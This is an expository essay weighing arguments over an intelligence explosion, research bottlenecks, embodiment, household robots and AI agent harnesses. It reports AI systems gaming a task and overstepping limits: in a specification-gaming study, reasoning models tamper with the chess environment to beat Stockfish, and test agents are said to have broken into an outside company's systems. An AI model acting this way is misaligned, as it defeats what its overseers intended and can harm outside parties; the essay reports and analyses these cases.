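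Yudkowsky could answer that machines would improve their surroundings much faster than early humans did. That may be true, but it needs evidence from somewhere other than chimpanzees.

### What Go can and can't show

According to Chollet, civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI over centuries, and this AI will be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky thinks this tacitly assumes that if civilisation puts great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. Deep Blue showed that this assumption does not always hold. He also cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. Adding more people to a problem evidently helps less than one might expect.

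Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero. People built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, and no one person could have reinvented it and then beaten the leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, and after three days it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning.

AlphaGo Zero still depended on civilisation, since people designed its learning method and made its chips. But it didn't need the accumulated human knowledge *of Go*, which is enough to refute the claim that no single system can surpass such a body of knowledge.

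Extending this to science is much harder, because most things in the world can't be practiced as fast as Go. AlphaZero, which learned chess in much the same way, played about 1,360 training games a second. A wheat breeder has to wait for the harvest to learn how well a new variety yields. She can plant a thousand plots at once, but if each cross depends on the previous year's results, ten rounds will take ten harvests.

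Go is therefore good evidence about problems that have a fast, accurate simulator or an easy way to check answers, but weak evidence about other problems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI advances begin to produce further AI advances, they expect the gains to come first in software, games, mathematics and related areas, and more slowly in messier areas.

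Yudkowsky has a further reply, which is that "some experience is necessary" doesn't imply "a lot of experience is necessary". This is correct, and his own example of a biased coin shows how to ask the question more precisely. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, he says, Laplace's rule will get to roughly three quarters within a dozen tosses and close to 73% after a couple of hundred. The typical error after $n$ tosses is about

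$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{n}},$$

which is 3 percentage points for 200 tosses. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,000. Someone who has nothing to go on except the tosses can't avoid this by being cleverer, because the information isn't there. At one toss a second, she needs about half an hour. At one a day, she needs more than five years.

How much a better mind would gain therefore depends on how many observations a problem requires and how quickly they become available. Chollet and Yudkowsky mostly argue about minds, and neither works this out for any important scientific problem.

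### Is science already slowing itself down?

Chollet uses science to test what self-improving systems do. Science produces technology, and technology produces better instruments and computers, which help scientists make further discoveries. He argues that if such loops led to explosive growth, science should have shown it by now. Instead, he says on the podcast, science consumes exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly. He cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The amount of significant discovery per year was roughly flat, even though far more people now work in science.

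Barak disagrees with the essay most on this point. He thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use earlier advances to make new ones. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers.

They could both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose every decade brings ten discoveries, and each makes an industry 5% more productive. The total number of discoveries grows linearly, but with the same inputs the industry produces 1.63 times as much after one decade and about 130 times as much after a century. A constant rate of discovery can therefore produce exponential growth in what people can do.

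Yudkowsky says that a graph of the world economy refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. It does, though growth of a few per cent a year is too slow to call an explosion. He broadly agrees that science has recently progressed at a steady rate, and blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single unified agent. He offers no evidence that bureaucracy is the cause. A more ordinary explanation, which would also apply to a unified agent, is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from farming to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort.

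### When thinking becomes ten times faster

Chollet's claim about bottlenecks has a simple mathematical form, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of it thinking and half of it physical trials. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes

$$\frac{50}{10} + 50 = 55 \text{ days},$$

or 55% of the original time. The tenfold improvement makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. If thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 50 days.

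More generally, if thinking takes a share $p$ of the time and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

times as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Chollet writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which amounts to saying that $p$, the share of time spent thinking, is small. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use ordinary computers and couldn't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. If the mix of thinking and other work stayed the same, $p$ would have to be about 98% for a 50-fold gain. He reaches his figure partly by supposing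 that the researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner.

The main weakness of the bottleneck argument is that an agent can change the work in this way, while the formula assumes that everything except the thinking stays the same. Suppose the 50 days of trials are ten five-day trials. An agent that thinks ten times faster could spend 20 days on analysis, equivalent to 200 days at the original speed, and choose its trials so well that four are enough. The project then takes 40 days, even though the agent spends longer thinking than it has to. If the trials don't depend on each other and the agent has enough equipment, it could think for five days and run all ten at once, finishing in ten days. With an accurate simulator, it might need no physical trials until a final check.

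None of this works when each trial depends on the one before, when the result takes a fixed time to appear, or when someone else has to give permission. Doctors need five years to directly measure how many patients survive that long. They can look for earlier signs, such as a shrinking tumour, but those are sometimes misleading.

Yudkowsky argues that intelligent agents will deliberately bypass bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when it ran short of some medieval necessity. This is a fair point about societies over centuries. He also imagines an agent that can design a protein to fold into any shape it wants, and suggests that it could build its own biological machinery and stop needing most of the human economy. But researchers can already design many new proteins by computer, and they still have to make them and test whether they work. Better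 design would reduce the number of tests, perhaps greatly, but they would still need a laboratory.

### More code, but few more releases

Software is a useful place to look for bottlenecks because AI has greatly sped up one stage of the work and developers leave records of the other stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on a task unattended.

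| What they counted | Activity with all the AI tools, as a multiple of activity without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files edited | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits came with a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They also found that the number of new apps had generally risen in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

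They estimate how well AI output can replace human effort at the next stage using a number called the elasticity of substitution. They find a value of 0.25, which means it is a poor replacement. For that value, their model implies that if the output of one stage rises by a factor $A$ and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the output of the next stage rises by a factor

$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3},$$

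where $\theta$ measures how strongly the next stage responds to small changes in what it receives. Take $\theta = 0.5$ as an invented value. Multiplying the earlier stage's output by 2.8 raises the next stage's output by 24%. Multiplying it by a million raises it by 26%. Past a certain point, almost all the extra code is wasted.

These results strongly support Chollet's claim that improving one part creates a bottleneck elsewhere. They are less informative about how long the bottleneck will last. The calculation holds human effort fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Autocomplete alone raised releases by only 10%, and the bottleneck has eased as the tools have improved. The tools in the study also mainly made code easier to produce. A mind that could also review code reliably and judge which apps people want would improve the slow stages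 themselves.

The study has other limits. Demirer and colleagues didn't assign the tools at random, although they checked that adopters and non-adopters had been following similar trends. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. New apps may also need more time to find users.

### AI that speeds up AI research

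Chollet's essay was about a particular loop, in which AI improves AI, and economists have now tried to measure its strength. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would keep accelerating without any more human researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$ is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, $u$ is how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and $c$ is how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms.

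They set $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate $c$ at about 6.5. The condition then becomes $u > 1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

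The current figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimate their gains, so the true figure is probably below 9%. But they also think it has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

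All of this is very uncertain. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They list possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments, but don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. It also wouldn't be safe to wait for visible acceleration before concluding that the loop is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which small improvements start to amplify themselves once feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of research, which can happen before anyone sees progress speed up. Rapid progress can also have causes other than this feedback.

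Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts that both use computing power. If they start out using equal amounts and AI makes only one of them ten times more efficient, the total falls to 55% of the original, as in the project with slow trials. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall, unless AI started improving the other part too. The loop could also speed up only the abilities that help with AI research, so AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the varied work that makes up most of the economy.

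Money can remove some bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) includes a second loop in which AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues use the same idea to explain how an AI company could turn better models into revenue, and revenue into chips and data. But this loop depends on construction and local politics, where faster thinking may not help much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

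## Does acting in the world require a body?

An agent can act in the world without a body of its own, because it can use networks, money and other people to carry out its decisions. But people who say that intelligence needs a body often mean something else, such as that a mind can't develop without one, or that a mind without one wouldn't know what its words refer to. These claims need different evidence. Someone paralysed from the neck down at forty can still run a company by giving instructions. Her case doesn't show whether a mind could develop, or understand words, without a body, because she grew up and learned to speak with a working one.

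### Robots without a central model

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for starting with a body. Most AI programs of the time reasoned about symbols that people had typed in. In a classic puzzle, a program had to work out how a monkey could reach some bananas, given a description of the boxes, the bananas and what was above what. The people who wrote the description had already decided which facts mattered. A question about whether the bananas were rotten would have required a different description. Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action.

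Rodney Brooks's robots mostly worked without a detailed internal picture of their surroundings. "The world is its own best model," he writes, because it is always up to date, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. He built the control programs in layers that each connected sensors to motors, and the lower layers kept working when he added more on top.

The first robot, Allen, had three layers. The bottom one kept it from hitting things by treating each sonar echo as a push away from an object. The push weakened with the square of the distance:

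$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the direction of object $i$ and $d_i$ is its distance. A wall one metre ahead pushes Allen backwards with a strength of 1, and a box two metres to its left pushes it to the right with a strength of 1/4, so it backs away and drifts slightly right. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then hurried off. The second layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so and combined it with the pushes. The third looked for distant places and headed towards them. The bottom layer might steer around a chair on the way, so the third had to check how far the robot had actually travelled and correct its course.

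Another robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its modules sent each other no messages. One module detected cans and lined the robot up with them. The arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. A six-legged robot called Genghis walked over rough ground with no central record of where its legs were.

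These robots show that a machine can behave sensibly in a cluttered room with very little internal modelling. But a later robot, Toto, needed a memory because it had to find its way to places it couldn't currently sense. It had a small program for each landmark, linked to the programs for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark's program along the links and guided the robot there. The linked programs were a map, although Brooks emphasises that Toto had no central store of data.

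People often told Brooks that they could make his robots fail by changing the robots' surroundings. He answered that preparing for unlikely puzzles makes a robot more complicated and less reliable, and that designers should concentrate on difficulties that arise naturally. He also thought it unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. This is a good defence of any specialist, including a chess engine, but it doesn't show that robots like Herbert lead to general intelligence. Brooks admitted that he was relying on hope, as were the researchers working with symbols. He did not yet know how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together.

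### Why walking is harder to build than chess

Brooks also argued from the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can sense and move.

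Moravec's paradox is a similar observation about machines. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was easier to make a computer match an adult at draughts or intelligence tests than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and perhaps less than 100,000 to refine abstract thought. We don't notice how difficult seeing is because the brain does it without conscious effort. An engineer copying it has to reproduce a great deal of design that nobody is aware of.

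The explanation is plausible, but a skill's age is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, and computers now do it well. A skill may also have taken a long time to evolve for reasons other than difficulty, such as a lack of the right conditions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on.

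Moravec's paradox, if true, is about what is hard to build, and it counts somewhat against the idea that reasoning requires a body. If machines can do well on intelligence tests before they can cross a room, at least some reasoning doesn't depend on being able to cross a room. Brooks considered a related objection, that evolution sped up once it had produced symbols, so AI researchers could skip the earlier stages. He replied that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than his. That is evidence about how to build robots, but it leaves open what a program with no body can do. Language models have since learned to write software and prove theorems, mainly from text. People with bodies wrote that text, so the models may have inherited much that people learned by seeing and touching, but they didn't need to see or touch anything themselves.

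### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain could learn to run an octopus's body, because he thinks a brain is specialised for its own body. In a passage quoted in MIRI's reply, he says the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and needs them to start controlling a human body.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the brain areas for movement may be rigid or merely biased, and that only evidence can settle which. He compares a rigid brain to the rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. A biased one would be like Laplace's rule if it started out as though it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first estimate is also 0.73, but it can learn. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, then after 1,000 tosses the estimate will be about

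$$\frac{72 + 70 + 1}{98 + 1{,}000 + 2} = 0.13,$$

and after 10,000 it will be below 0.08. A biased brain could likewise get used to eight limbs, though perhaps not before something ate the octopus.

He then argues that it doesn't matter much, because people have other ways to learn. In his example, people steering an octopus-like robot from a control desk could think about what each lever does, or write a program that learns to coordinate the arms. This is a good reply to the idea that a mind can only work through the body it evolved with. But the people at the desk grew up with ordinary bodies, so the example doesn't show that a mind could develop without one.

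### People who have never walked

People born with severe limits on movement are better evidence about development. Children with the more severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues published tests of 96 children and adolescents with the disease and found that their general intelligence was in the normal range. The Irish writer Christy Brown, who was born with severe cerebral palsy, wrote and painted with his left foot, the only limb he could control well. A single case can't show what usually happens, but his shows that a person can become a writer without ever having skilful hands.

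All of these people could see, hear and feel, and others carried them around and brought them things. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later learned language through touch, so a mind can manage with far less sensation than usual. But nobody has grown up without any sensation, and a child who did would probably not develop much of a mind. That might be true only of human brains, which evolved in children who always had senses, just as the visual system evolved in children who nearly always had light.

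A human mind can develop with very little movement and some senses missing, though it probably needs some contact with the world. Machines don't seem to need a body for many intelligent abilities, since language models have acquired them without one. Whether a machine could acquire the full range of human abilities this way is still unknown.

The mathematician David Mumford thinks the abilities most relevant to acting in the world take humans about 20 years to develop (*AIs and Humans with Agency*, 2026). At four or five, children begin to understand that other people have beliefs and desires, and to remember past events and imagine future ones. They can't yet make plans that have several parts or include alternatives in case something goes wrong. That ability matures only in adolescence. Meanwhile, a fatty insulation called myelin grows around the long nerve fibres that connect the sensory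 areas of the brain to the frontal lobes, which people use to plan.

Mumford therefore proposes that an AI office assistant should start as an apprentice and learn about its co-workers' jobs and personalities, partly from its own mistakes. One language model would serve many such agents, each with its own workplace. He calls this a Shesha architecture, after a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. But most of what he wants the apprentice to learn doesn't require a body. A new employee who works from home learns about her colleagues, and finds out when she has annoyed them, through messages and calls.

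### Do words need a body behind them?

A machine could have many abilities and still not know what its words refer to. Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not acquire intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. On this view, we know what a hammer is because we grew up among people who use hammers. Ragnar Fjelland defends Dreyfus's conclusion in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020).

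Part of the argument is that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, which puts the bicycle on a curve and brings it upright. For a given amount of tilt, the curvature she needs depends on her speed $v$:

$$\text{curvature} \propto \frac{1}{v^2}$$

A cyclist riding twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp to stay balanced. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help them ride. If programmers have to write down every rule a computer follows, they can't give it tacit knowledge, which nobody can state. But neural networks learn from examples without explicit rules, and Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge. He thinks it could do this only because Go belongs to an idealised world, unlike the one people live in.

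Fjelland also argues that people find causes by intervening and watching what changes, and that computers can't intervene because they are "not in the world". Data can show that two things go together without showing which causes the other. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, one water company's customers had 315 deaths per 10,000 households, compared with 37 for another company's. The physician John Snow suspected the water and intervened by putting a contaminated pump out of use.

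Intervening is often the best way to find a cause, but it doesn't require a body. A program can randomly show each half of a web page's visitors a different version of the page, then count how many people in each group buy something. Ma and Narayanan (2026) generalise this point in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They argue that intelligence needs grounding, by which they mean linking symbols consistently to things outside the symbols. They also argue that an agent can get this grounding in a purely digital environment if it can act there and see the results. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it has learned something directly about what "file" and "delete" refer to.

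The same agent has no such contact with physical things. Ma and Narayanan concede that a feel for physical things may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires that feel. This follows from their definition of intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. Someone who thinks intelligence includes knowing how a full cup behaves when you tilt it will not accept that definition.

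People can learn a word without having the sense it seems to depend on. In the 1980s, psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl blind since early infancy. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children in blindfolds raised their faces. When they told her she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it. When they then told her she could look at it, she explored it with her hands. Kelli had attached "look" to touch, the sense that worked most like sight for her. She did have hands, so her case doesn't show that text alone would be enough, but it does show that learning a word like "look" requires much less than a normal human body.

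Mumford doubts that language models understand even the phrase "real world", because they have no senses and have read about vast numbers of imaginary worlds. The worry is reasonable, since a novel and a news report can describe the same street in the same words. But a model with access to other software can do some checking, for example by trying to book a hotel room and finding that the hotel doesn't exist.

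Fjelland's own test of understanding is outdated. He asked a chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It called the question dumb but couldn't explain why, which he says any child could do. Current language models can usually explain what is wrong with such questions. If a critic replies that the models are repeating what people have written, then failing such a test was never the real reason for denying that computers understand.

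Some critics think senses would not be enough either. The philosopher Anders Søgaard imagined a machine with a camera that learns what words refer to. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, object that he assumes the machine has a will, and therefore consciousness, that motivates it to understand. If the machine lacks will and consciousness, giving it a body won't supply them.

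The most direct way to learn what a word refers to is contact with the thing itself. A body provides this for hammers and cups, and software can provide it for files and bank balances. People also refer successfully to electrons and Napoleon, though they know them only through instruments or other people's words. Nobody has settled how much a system can learn about reference from text alone, but a body is not the only other source.

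### Can machines cope with natural environments?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who also reject Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, think machines will fail in natural surroundings whatever equipment they have. Machine learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often. If they do, a system that does well on the training examples can be expected to do well on the new cases. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings keep changing in ways that break this assumption, so a system's past success does not guarantee future success.

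They express this in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, which sounds like a good bet. But someone who wins half the time multiplies her money by

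$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

per round. If a large number of people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, the expected average is about $13,150, because a few of them become enormously rich, while a typical player ends up with about 50 cents.

A very simple program could still do well at this gamble. If it stakes only a quarter of its money each round, a win multiplies the total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, and $100 typically becomes about $186 after 100 rounds. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't prevent a machine from doing well. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think lack such regular patterns. Their argument then depends entirely on the claim that natural environments have too few patterns for a machine to use, but humans and other animals find plenty of usable patterns in those environments.

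William Rapaport gives a similar reply in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In their earlier book, Landgrebe and Smith say that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine meant to replace humans at complex tasks in natural environments. Rapaport points out that humans don't make exact predictions either. They act on partial models of the world and often succeed. A balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing, and the extra information would only distract her. A self-driving car doesn't have to be perfectly safe either. It might cause some kinds of accident that human drivers never do and still be an improvement if there are fewer serious accidents in total.

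Rapaport also points out that saying we "cannot" fully model complex systems could mean either that nobody currently knows how or that no method could exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith need to show the second, but their evidence supports only the first. They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine, but no law rules out general AI the way the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

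Rapaport's argument, like the human-dependence reply, takes a standard that critics set for machines and applies it to people. It also has the same limitation, since it shows that a machine doesn't need a perfect model but not that any existing machine has a good enough one.

That has to be tested, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that the usual tests are unreliable. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that AI models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Scores on the test may therefore be too high because of memorised solutions, or too low because some of the flawed problems rejected correct answers. In a footnote, Landgrebe and Smith grant that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review their work.

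Their argument gives no special reason to think that a machine needs a body. A robot and a share-trading program both face changing surroundings, and if the mathematics were as hopeless as they think, both would fail.

### Acting through networks, money and people

Software already has large effects on the world without a body. In 2012, a fault in the American firm Knight Capital's trading software caused it to send many unintended orders, which lost the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site by changing how fast they spun. But Knight's software didn't choose its result, and people chose Stuxnet's target and wrote its instructions, so these cases are better evidence of software's power than of its agency.

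Ma and Narayanan imagine a case closer to agency, in which a language model on a server has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, compares what each kind of work earns, and does more of what pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and passes identity checks for it but contributes no ideas. This is a thought experiment that assumes computing costs nothing, but a person could do each step from her bed with a laptop and a helpful friend, and we would say that she had earned the money.

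One objection is that software always has a body, because it runs on a physical computer. Ma and Narayanan reply that a computation doesn't depend on the physical form of the machine that runs it. The same program can run on a laptop or a server. It needs hardware and electricity, but a server has no limbs and doesn't sense the room around it. If such hardware counts as a body, every chess engine has one too, so having a body no longer explains the difference between a chess engine and a person.

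*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that a language model in the right setting can use the internet through a browser, keyboard and mouse, but doubts that the model is an autonomous agent, because it doesn't define or govern itself. This doubt relies on the demanding sense of agency, in which an agent must maintain itself. A system that fails this standard can still bring about chosen results.

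Mumford's own examples suggest that language models have already made decisions that affect the real world, although he wrote in May 2026 that they had answered questions and solved problems but not yet made such decisions. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model manage a person's email and files, sometimes deleted important files and answered emails in the wrong tone. When Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and Claude ordered a whole stock of cubes and lost money on them. These decisions were poor, but they affected real files and money. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test in July had broken into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

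An agent therefore doesn't need its own body to affect the world, but it needs something physical to move objects for it. A company director who wants a warehouse built pays builders. Software can also pay people, or it can send commands to machines. If nobody is willing to help, its physical abilities depend on the available robots.

### What robots can do in unfamiliar homes

Mumford says that a toddler in a crowded room still does things extremely difficult for robots, and that no robot has mastered folding sheets and clothes or picking up every object in a living room. He gives no success rates. He is right about the toddler, but robots had made more progress with laundry than he suggests.

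In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 on two-armed, wheeled robots in three homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and objects in drawers. The model's training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 other homes. The robots still made mistakes, particularly with unfamiliar drawer handles. Later that year, the company let a successor, π*0.6, practise specific jobs and learn from its own attempts and from human corrections. It made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry, succeeding at least 90% of the time on most of these jobs. The practice roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest jobs. In one trial, it folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

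Wider tests gave lower scores. A 2025 contest called the BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 long household chores in a simulator, and the winning system scored about 26%, even with credit for partly finished chores. Long chores are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If a robot notices every failed step and can retry it once, its chance of completing each step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing the whole task rises to about 95%. So a robot that notices when it has dropped a sock may be much more useful than one that drops slightly fewer socks.

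To notice such things, a robot needs some expectation of what its actions will do, which a chess engine gets from the rules of chess. Mumford describes a way to learn it that Yann LeCun's team has tried on simple robotic tasks. One network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, $z_t$, that keeps what matters for movement. Another predicts the next list from the current one and the robot's action, $a_t$:

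$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

Training reduces the difference between the robot's prediction and what its camera shows next. The robot can then search for a series of actions that should turn the current scene into a target scene. Mumford thinks the method might eventually teach robots to do what a two-year-old can do with her hands, but he doubts it would also teach them how to behave around people.

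## How far do today's AI agents depend on surroundings made for them?

Today's AI agents depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They also depend on software that people write for them, which can greatly affect how well they perform. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with one piece of supporting software and 99.9% with another. In longer jobs, such as research or running a shop, agents can handle much of the technical work, but people still supply a lot of the judgement.

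### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It can't open a file or send an email, and it normally keeps nothing from one call to the next. A harness turns it into an agent by running a loop. If $c_t$ is the text the model receives at step $t$, known as its context, the loop is

$$y_t = M(c_t), \qquad o_t = \text{run}(y_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \text{update}(c_t, y_t, o_t).$$

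The model $M$ reads the context and returns text, $y_t$. If the text contains a request to use a tool, such as a web search, the harness runs the tool and collects the result, $o_t$. It then adds the request and the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

This is Sutton and Barto's loop between agent and environment, with the harness carrying signals both ways. The tools determine what the agent can do. The update step matters as much, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. In a long job, the harness has to drop old text, replace it with a summary, or save notes that the model can look up later. The model can no longer use anything the harness drops without saving.

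A chess engine can be one of an agent's tools. Suppose the captain of a chess club asks an agent to help her prepare for Saturday's opponent. The agent finds the opponent's published games, sends the positions to Stockfish, notices that he often goes wrong in one opening, and emails her a page of advice. The agent helped by knowing when to use the engine and what to do with its answers, without becoming a strong chess player itself. An engine's narrow skill can therefore have effects outside the game when a broader system uses it.

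In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could become able to do every kind of work without any single system being a general agent. The work would be divided among a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep growing. The collection as a whole would be general, and no part would need broad goals.

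AI in 2026 partly matches this picture, since agents use search engines, calculators and other specialised programs. But a single language model often chooses the tools and pursues one goal over many steps. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen gave a reason to expect this. An AI that can act is usually more useful than one that only advises, because a person has to approve every step the adviser suggests, and people are slow. The club captain could run each search herself, but she asked the agent so that she wouldn't have to. Drexler allowed for agents as one kind of service, so their existence doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that people will often choose an agent when they could use separate services.

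### Winning at chess without playing better

Drexler thought bounded services would be easier to control. A chess experiment shows how an agent with more ways to act can be harder to control. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (February 2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language-model agents a computer's command line and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess engine the models had almost no chance of beating by normal play.

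Some of the models interfered with the game instead of playing it. OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37% of runs and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried it in about 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't reason at length before answering, did it only when the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. A later version of the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 also often interfered without being told this.

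The models had instructions to win and to explore the computer, but none to play fairly. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would break an explicit rule. A language model that could only submit legal moves, as Stockfish does, couldn't have interfered. The command line made interference possible, though Stockfish couldn't have used one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had similarly wide access.

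### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, measures how well agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with humans.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system for managing context, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and replaces long histories with summaries, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

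| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

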